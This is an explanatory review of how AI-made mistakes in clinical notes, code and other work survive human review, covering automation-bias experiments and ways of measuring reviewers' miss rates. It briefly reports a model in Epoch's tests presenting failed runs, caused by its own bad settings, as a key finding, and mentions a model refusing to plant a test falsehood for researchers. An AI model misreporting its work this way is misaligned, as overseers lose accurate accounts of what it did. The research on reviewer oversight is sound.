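# How AI errors survive into finished human work

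## How a model's mistake ends up in finished work

Much professional work now starts as the output of an AI model, which a person then reviews and signs off. Doctors approve notes that software drafted during the consultation, and programmers accept code that a model suggested. Reviewers remove many of the models' mistakes, but some still reach a patient, a court or a customer. A mistake survives when a model makes it and a reviewer misses it, so research on the subject draws on the psychology of automation as much as on computer science.

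### One patient record, from draft to screening letter

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London, who did not have diabetes, received an invitation to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes. Nolan (2025) reported in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the man's medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool that helps practice staff process incoming documents. He had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis, but the summary omitted this and listed chest pain, shortness of breath, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of medicines with doses, none of it true. It also gave the source of the document as "Health Hospital" on 456 Care Road, Health City.

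The practice did have a human check. An NHS representative told Nolan that a medical summariser, who condenses incoming documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and started on a corrected version, but was distracted and saved the original. The screening invitation presumably resulted from that entry. A nurse discovered the error at a routine blood test by asking the man about his diabetes.

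A model's mistake passes through several stages before it reaches finished work, and the outcome can change at each. The model generates an output with a mistake in it, and a person who sees the output either notices the mistake or does not. Someone who notices it may correct it well, correct it badly or, as in London, correct it and lose the correction. Then the person releases the work. The more common failure comes earlier, when the person does not notice the mistake. For example, a doctor reads a drafted reply to a patient, sees nothing wrong with a false sentence and sends the reply unchanged.

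The NHS representative called the London case a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both descriptions are fair, and arguing over which is right is unproductive without separate terms for the source of a mistake and its survival into finished work.

### The terms

An *AI-origin error* is a mistake that the model makes first, whether or not it reaches the finished work. The invented diabetes would have been an AI-origin error even if the summariser had deleted it. A *propagated error* is an AI-origin error that is still present in the finished work or determines what the work concludes. The diabetes became a propagated error when the practice filed the summary. An error can also propagate when none of the model's text survives, such as when a doctor follows wrong advice and writes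 up the diagnosis in fresh words. A *human-origin error* is a mistake the person makes, including damage to AI output that was correct. If the summariser had changed a correct dose to a wrong one, the wrong dose would be a human-origin error. Saving the wrong file was a human slip, but the false diagnosis in the file came from the model, so the diabetes entry counts as a propagated error.

Mistakes in an output also differ in form. A *commission error* is a false or harmful element that the output includes, like the diabetes. An *omission error* is something needed that the output leaves out, like the tonsillitis. Some errors involve both. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was wrongly told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage. The test result had read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe, a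 tool that transcribes and writes up consultations, had dropped the word "null". The fault began as an omission, but it is better classed as a commission error because the record contains a false statement that anyone can compare with the test result.

Other terms describe the person. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, for whatever reason. One possible reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice while neglecting contrary evidence. Another is *anchoring*, the pull of a first answer or draft on the final one, even when the person revises it. If a patient had a sore throat and the draft says "likely angina", a doctor who softens this to "possible angina" is still anchored to the draft. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, contrasts clinicians who form their own hypotheses before consulting a system with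 clinicians who start from its output and defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale, not as observed types of doctor.

Finally, *verification cost* is the time, effort and skill needed to find out whether an output is right. It varies widely from one sentence to the next. Anyone can see that "Health City" is wrong. But Futurism, retelling a New York Times report, describes an AI-drafted reply that reassured a patient she had received a hepatitis B vaccine, although the software had no access to her vaccination records. Such a sentence looks normal, and checking it means opening another record. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there concluded physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would spend writing their own. Reviewers who want to save time therefore have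 a reason to check less.

### Where research on automation bias began

The idea comes from aviation. Aircraft makers and regulators had automated more and more of the flight deck to reduce human error. Two psychologists, Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the automated aids would also cause errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a direct test. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students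 with the aid that it could fail and that their other instruments never did.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid's wrong instructions caused even more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of six, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one student followed none. Blind faith does not explain why they followed most of the wrong instructions, since they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

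Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Judging from Skitka's figures, they got about eleven more events right where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed. An aid can improve the total while causing mistakes that people working alone would almost never make. To see both effects, a researcher needs an *unaided baseline*, the error rate of comparable people doing the same items without AI.

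Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots because students at a desktop simulator have little at stake and might be careless. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. Those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create that feeling experimentally, performance did not change significantly, so feeling accountable may be more a sign of a careful pilot than a way to make pilots careful. The pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues they had expected, which is a problem for any study that relies on asking people whether they checked.

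Skitka used "omission" for a person's failure to act because the aid was silent, and "commission" for a person's following a wrong instruction. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) is one paper that still uses the words this way. With written drafts, it is more practical to apply them to the text, because a reviewer may face both kinds of fault in one paragraph.

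### How a draft differs from an alarm

Each message from the aid in Skitka's study was about one event, and a person could check it by glancing at a gauge. A draft report may contain dozens of claims that each take separate effort to check, often without any similarly quick reference. When software writes a note from a spoken consultation, the closest thing to a gauge may be the clinician's own memory of the conversation.

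Clinicians also answer an alarm with a yes or no, but they edit a draft, and editing is easy to mistake for checking. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned long paragraphs into lists, moved surgical history under the right heading and cut repeated text. A clinician can make many edits of this second kind and leave a false sentence unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all AI-drafted replies in live pilots needed edits before sending, which shows that doctors change the drafts but not whether they verify them.

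Omissions are especially hard to catch because a draft that leaves out an allergy can still read well. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that the reader has to notice that something is missing, with no wrong text to correct. It also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but did not remove them all. In simulations, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each AI-drafted note.

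Many organisations nevertheless rely on review to catch every error. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, acknowledges that its workflow relies on expert reviewers to detect every critical error before a letter goes out, and that automation bias and the pressure of real work may cause them to miss some.

### Why better models do not settle the matter

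The number of propagated errors is the number of AI-origin errors that people see multiplied by the *miss rate*, the share of those errors that remain in the finished work. Improving the model directly changes only the number of errors people see and may raise the miss rate, so propagated errors may not fade as models improve.

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 drafts and reviewers miss 30% of these mistakes, so three bad drafts get through. A better model errs in only 4 of every 100 drafts, but its reviewers relax because they seldom find anything. If they miss 75% of the mistakes, three bad drafts still get through. Once the model errs in fewer than 3 drafts per 100, fewer bad drafts get through than before, even if reviewers catch nothing. But people also give more work to a model they have found reliable, so the total number of mistakes that get through can grow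 while the rate per draft falls.

Skitka's experiment suggests that miss rates may rise as an aid becomes more reliable, since people did badly with one that was right 94% of the time, but she tested only that level of reliability. Another reason to expect a rise, unrelated to attention, is that the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. The researcher and writer Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations and are harder to describe as a result. He gives this as his reason for showing them by example.

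*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the amount of text they may generate, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The finding would look plausible to a reader of the finished write-up, who would have to check the experiment's settings to find the fault.

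Epoch's October tests covered six models and 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a human had submitted it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tested these two newer models and four others in November, none of the six met the employee standard.

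These scores are not error rates as defined above, because a cluttered chart loses marks without stating anything false. The 11 tasks also come from one research group and are a small sample of all work. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Reviewers have the most reason to stop checking on tasks like this one, where the model is usually right.

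A strong model also doesn't guarantee a strong result from the person using it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That model is now old, and the trial used written case descriptions instead of patients. Still, the trial shows doctors failing to benefit from output that was mostly right, a loss that counting only propagated errors would miss.

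### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers need to choose what to count and what to compare it with so that they don't confuse the model's mistakes with the reviewer's. They can use controlled experiments to estimate the miss rate and learn what changes it. In many of these experiments, they put a *planted error*, a mistake they already know about, into AI output and see whether people remove it. This makes the experiments less realistic, since participants may be more alert than they would be at work, or care less.

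Tracing errors in deployed systems can show how often they survive in real use. This requires *provenance*, a record of whether the model or the person produced each line, sentence or decision. Many workplaces keep no such record. Documented cases, like the London one, show how a particular failure happened and what it led to. They can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed.

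Surveys can show what people believe they do. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of those using AI scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. These figures are useful for understanding workload and attitudes, but they cover only the errors that doctors noticed.

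## Measuring AI-origin errors separately from human errors

An audit of finished work can measure the error rate, but the rate alone does not show whether the model or its reviewers made the mistakes. Suppose an audit of 1,000 items finds 87 wrong. Reviewers may have missed 60 of the model's mistakes and introduced the other 27 by changing correct output. Or they may have missed only 10 and introduced 77. The error rate is 8.7% either way, but reviewers in the first case need to check more carefully, while those in the second need to change less and could do worse if warned to distrust the model.

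Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that very different patterns of behaviour can produce the same accuracy figure. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no decisions. If the final decisions are also right 70% of the time, people may have followed anything from 40% to 100% of the model's recommendations. Someone who followed all of them corrected none of the model's mistakes, while someone who followed 40% corrected every mistake but also rejected 30 of every 70 correct recommendations.

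For yes-or-no decisions, their equations recover the breakdown from three totals: the model's accuracy, the share of recommendations that people followed, and the final accuracy. Solving for the wrong recommendations that people followed, as a share of all decisions, gives:

wrong recommendations followed = (share followed + 100% − model accuracy − final accuracy) ÷ 2

If the model was right on 900 of the 1,000 yes-or-no items, people followed it on 933, and their final answers were right on 913, then people accepted a wrong model answer on (93.3 + 100 − 90 − 91.3) ÷ 2 = 6% of items, or 60. The method works because a person who rejects a wrong "yes" ends up with the right "no". These totals are not enough for written work, because someone who deletes a false sentence from a draft can replace it with another false one.

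Even a full breakdown by origin leaves open whether the AI made any difference, since the person might have made the same mistake alone.

### Three counts

The *provenance count* is the number of propagated errors. It requires provenance records, which version history can sometimes supply for code.

The *counterfactual count* is the number of mistakes in the finished work that the person would not have made without AI. It excludes a propagated error if the person would have got the item wrong anyway. It can also include a human-origin error, such as when a correct but surprising draft leads someone to introduce a mistake they would not have made alone.

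The *net count* is the number of errors people make with AI minus the number they make without it. It can be negative because AI also prevents errors.

A developer who wants to fix the model needs the provenance count. Someone asking whether the AI caused a particular harm needs the counterfactual. An organisation deciding whether to use the tool needs the net count, preferably weighted by how serious the errors are.

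### A worked example

Of the same 1,000 items, the model gets 100 wrong. People correct 40 of those mistakes and miss the other 60, and they introduce errors into 27 of the 900 items that the model got right. Comparable people without AI get 20% of items wrong. We assume for now that this 20% is independent of everything else, so people working alone would have got a fifth of the items wrong in every group.

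| Items | Errors unaided | Errors with AI | Would have happened anyway | New | Avoided | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong (100) | 20 | 60 | 12 | 48 | 8 | +40 |
| Model right (900) | 180 | 27 | about 5 | about 22 | about 175 | −153 |
| All (1,000) | 200 | 87 | about 17 | about 70 | about 183 | −113 |

The provenance count is 60. People would have got 12 of those items wrong without AI, so 48 of the propagated errors are new. They would also have got 8 of the 40 items they corrected wrong without AI, so they avoided 8 errors. The net excess on the 100 items is therefore 48 − 8 = 40, the same as 60 errors with AI minus 20 without.

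Across all the items, AI use cuts errors from 200 to 87, but it triples errors on the items where the model is wrong. A manager who sees only the total would not know this. About 70 of the 87 errors, including about 22 of the 27 human-origin errors, are mistakes that people would not have made alone.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because people and models may find the same items hard. If unaided people would get 50 of the model's 100 bad items wrong instead of 20, the same 60 misses produce a net excess of 10 errors instead of 40, even though the miss rate is still 60%.

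People who would have erred alone may also be worse at spotting the model's mistakes. This affects how many of the 60 propagated errors are new, but not the net excess, which depends only on the totals of 60 and 20. If all 20 of the errors people would have made alone fall on items where they missed the model's mistake, 40 of the propagated errors are new. If none do, all 60 are new. An experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without AI can therefore measure the net excess directly, but on its own it can only put the counterfactual count within a range.

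### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

To narrow that range, researchers often ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and let them revise. They use the initial answer as a proxy for what the person would have answered alone. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) classifies the outcomes when there are two possible answers. The last column applies this scheme to the worked example, treating the unaided answers as initial answers.

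| Initial answer | AI advice | Final answer | Label | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 175 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 32 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | None | 22 |
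| Right | Right | Right | None | 698 |

Researchers summarise such data with four common measures. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for all of them:

| Measure | Formula | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI ÷ all answers | 933 ÷ 1,000 = 93% |
| Switch fraction | Answers switched to match the AI ÷ initial disagreements | 223 ÷ 260 = 86% |
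| Relative AI reliance | Correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) | 175 ÷ 180 = 97% |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) | 32 ÷ 80 = 40% |

The agreement and switch fractions both rise when people follow more advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Schemmer's two measures separate right advice from wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong initial answers that people fix when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right initial answers that people keep when the AI is wrong. In the worked example, people take right advice almost every time, but they also give up a correct answer 60% of the time when the AI contradicts it.

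Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews by design. People who received only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. Among participants who also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance was 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and relative self-reliance was about the same at 69%. The highlights seem to have helped people accept good advice but not resist bad advice. This effect would have been hard to see from final accuracy alone, which was 54% without highlights and 56% with them.

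A combined score can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations increased it by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance, so they missed about 60% of it either way.

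### What initial answers cannot show

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the initial answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. This removes 740 of the 1,000 items in the worked example, including 12 of the 60 propagated errors and 22 of the 27 spoiled items. Advice that confirms a wrong first answer might also stop someone from reconsidering it, and neither relative measure would detect that.

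Whether the excluded cases count as "overreliance" also depends on the definition. In the worked example, the broad definition gives 60 cases, the same as the provenance count, while Schemmer's narrower definition gives 48, the number of new propagated errors. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, find worse conflicts among three naming schemes. The term for giving up a wrong answer for correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer's, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Comparing overreliance rates between studies therefore requires checking which outcomes each study counts.

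Asking for an initial answer can also change what people do next. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess. Other researchers have used the same step as a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes users think before they accept AI output, and He and colleagues describe it as one of three such functions that reduced overreliance. A study that always asks for an initial answer may therefore find a lower miss rate than people would have in ordinary use. But when Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, those who answered before seeing the advice were about as accurate as those who saw it straight away.

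Over many trials, the initial answers people give before seeing the AI's advice can come to reflect its mistakes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people to diagnose made-up patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person used two AI tools for 60 cases each, and one tool had been trained on data with far too many dengue cases. While using that tool, people increasingly diagnosed dengue in their initial answers, so their later initial answers were no longer a true unaided baseline. A separate group that never sees the AI avoids this problem.

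When people work from an AI draft, there is usually no initial human answer to compare it with. Few people would write a whole report before reading the AI's version, since the draft is supposed to save them that work. Even if they did, the two texts would not match sentence by sentence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed asked for an initial answer, and that 20 used lay participants or crowd workers. These studies are good evidence on how people treat advice about a single decision, but weaker evidence on how professionals review a document.

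### Following too much advice or the wrong advice

People can lose accuracy by following AI advice too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up these problems and can produce contradictions. In several experiments where people with AI did worse than the AI alone, most of the lost accuracy came from wrong advice that people had accepted. This suggests that they should follow the AI less, although the AI's better performance alone seems to suggest the opposite.

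Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from the person's own. They then compare four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and makes the best choice each time.
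- The *constrained benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real people did, but can choose in which cases.
- The *actual score* is what the real people achieved.

The gap between benchmark and baseline is the most that people and AI could gain by working together. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as a share of it:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

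discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 60 and the person on 40, and the details of each case always reveal who is right. Always following the AI would score 60, and an ideal decision-maker would score 100. The person follows the AI 70 times, but it is right in only 45 of those cases. In the other 30 cases, the person is right 15 times, for a total score of 60. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would take all 60 of its correct answers and only 10 wrong ones, and score 90. The person therefore falls 40 points short of the ideal. Following the AI too often accounts for 10 of those points, a reliance loss of 25%, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 30, a discrimination loss of 75%. Telling this person to follow the AI a little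 less would not help much, because the bigger problem is distinguishing its good advice from its bad.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants answered law-school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because people over-relied on the AI. In the re-analysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Training people to trust the AI less in general would not have addressed that problem.

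A re-analysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews found that the AI was far better than the participants, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI, however well they used its advice.

For their main results, Guo and colleagues effectively used hindsight to calculate the ideal scores. This can overstate how well anyone could have done, but they report that a more cautious calculation supported their conclusions. Their framework also requires knowing what the person would have answered alone, so it is hard to apply to drafts.

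### Scoring how well people check a draft

If researchers know which statements in a draft are false, they can measure checking without an initial answer. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) treat checking as a detection task in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. The *hit rate* is the share of errors that a person corrects, which is 100% minus the miss rate if every other error remains. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of true statements that the person changes. A test that scores only hits rewards people for distrusting the draft, since someone who rewrites everything would catch every error.

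The two rates combine into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A person who changes right and wrong items equally often has a d′ of zero. In the worked example, people correct 40 of 100 wrong items and change 27 of 900 right ones, so the hit rate is 40%, the false-alarm rate is 3% and d′ is about 1.6. They clearly have some ability to tell good output from bad, and they miss so many errors partly because they seldom change anything. How readily someone should make changes depends on how common errors are and on how much harm a missed error does compared with an unnecessary change.

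Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills along these lines, and their evidence so far comes from simulated candidates. When they instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. They also found that a model corrected every error in a draft when it had the source material too, so researchers need to know whether participants are checking the draft themselves or pasting it into another AI.

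### Comparing unaided work with correct and wrong AI output

Researchers can estimate both the harm from wrong AI output and the benefit from correct output by randomly assigning people to three groups that work on the same items. One group works unaided, one receives correct AI output and one receives wrong AI output. Using the same items matters because the model's natural mistakes may fall on harder items, where unaided people also do worse.

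With the worked example's figures, the error rates would be 20% unaided, 3% with correct output and 60% with wrong output. Wrong output adds 40 percentage points and correct output removes 17. Researchers can then estimate the net effect for a model with any error rate:

net effect = (share wrong × 40) − (share right × 17)

For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this gives 4 − 15.3 = −11.3 points, or 113 fewer errors per 1,000 items, as before. The tool would add more errors than it prevented if it were wrong on more than about 30% of items. This assumes that people behave the same however often the model errs. But people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they may soon stop trusting the model if they see only wrong output. One solution is to assign items instead of people to the three conditions, so that each person sees mostly correct output with an occasional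 planted error.

Comparing overall error rates can still understate the model's influence. Suppose the correct dose of a medicine is 5 mg and researchers plant 50 mg in the model's draft. Among people working unaided, 20% get the dose wrong, but only 1% write 50 mg. Among those given the draft, 60% get it wrong and 55% write 50 mg. The overall error rate rises by 40 percentage points, but the rate of the planted error rises by 54. The 14-point difference comes from people who would otherwise have made a different mistake. This matters if people working alone usually write 6 mg, because 50 mg is ten times the correct dose.

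The most direct way to show that an error came from the AI is to test whether people who saw the planted error repeat it more often than unaided people make it. This test needs questions with more than two possible answers, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. It also misses partial anchoring, as when someone changes a planted dose of 50 mg to 30 mg but doesn't fully correct it. Researchers can detect this by comparing how far the answers in each arm are from the planted value.

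The choice of planted error affects how easy the results are to interpret. Peh and colleagues define a serious failure partly as one that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. If unaided people never make a particular mistake, every copy of it in the AI arm is both a propagated error and a new one, so all three counts agree for that mistake. But an error that no competent person would make may also be unusually easy to spot. More plausible errors are a harder test of checking, but researchers need a larger unaided arm to estimate how often people make them alone. Many omissions also require a larger unaided arm, because people leave things out without AI too. For example, a lawyer may not notice that a clause is missing.

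## Experiments with wrong advice in diagnosis and grading

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to categorise mammograms by how suspicious they look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

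| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. In a clinic, such mistakes can lead to unnecessary tests.

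The radiologists were willing to disagree with the system, but they often did so when it was right. When it suggested the correct category, they chose a different one about a fifth of the time.

These figures imply that inexperienced radiologists missed at most about 80% of the wrong suggestions, because some may have rejected the suggested category and chosen another wrong one. The study also has no unaided baseline, which the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% of the images right alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. With a baseline of 75%, the gain would be about 5 points and the loss about 55.

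An experiment on brain scans shows how useful a baseline can be. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, in 20 scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the readers' ratings changed as follows:

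| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Without AI, the three groups gave nearly the same ratings, so the differences in the last column reflect how they responded to the AI rather than how well they read scans. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the very experienced readers did not change their ratings at all. The mammography study cannot show whether the suggestions misled its very experienced radiologists, or whether they were similarly resistant and had difficult images.

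### Physicians trained to use AI

Training is an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial ran in the summer of 2025.

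Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. A random half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

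These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases had no planted error. If the physicians did as well as the first group on those three, they lost about 28 points on the others. Some physicians also never saw the errors, since about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

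Every participant had taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. No group worked unaided either, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of any benefit from correct advice. That benefit may be small, since access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores in the earlier trial that Sánchez reviewed. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites newer evidence that physicians with AI training may gain more from such tools. If so, less of the difference comes from physicians doing worse than they would have done alone.

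### Does it matter that the advice came from AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the effect in this trial may not be automation bias. A mistaken colleague or a textbook error might have misled the physicians just as much.

This objection is about why the errors happen, not how many there are, but the cause matters for prevention. Warning people about AI makes sense if they trust machines too much, but it may do little if they would follow any advice they receive before making up their minds.

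Researchers can test the objection by giving people the same wrong advice and telling some it came from an AI and others it came from a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short description, with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to either an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

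Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, and labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists did rate the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI. What people say about AI advice may therefore be a poor guide to whether they follow it.

Results varied widely between physicians. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. Wrong advice had a large effect on X-rays where the problem was in an often-overlooked place, such as behind the heart. The evidence on diagnosis therefore supports the objection.

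An experiment on school grading had more mixed results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade one student exercise each. The exercise had five answers and came with a list showing which were right and which were wrong, along with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this score to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

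The suggested score of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers graded work with four of five answers right, so the fair score was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others graded work with only one right answer, so the fair score was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's score and the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

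| Suggested score | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label after adjustment. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. In a separate test, the label's effect did depend on whether the suggestion was too harsh or too lenient.

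The average gap for harsh scores was 53% of the planted 3-point error under the AI label and 46% under the colleague label. Most of the gap therefore appeared under both labels, and deference to AI in particular can explain only the smaller remaining part. Some of the gap may not come from the suggestion, since no group graded without a suggested score and some teachers commented that they take illness or family circumstances into account when they grade.

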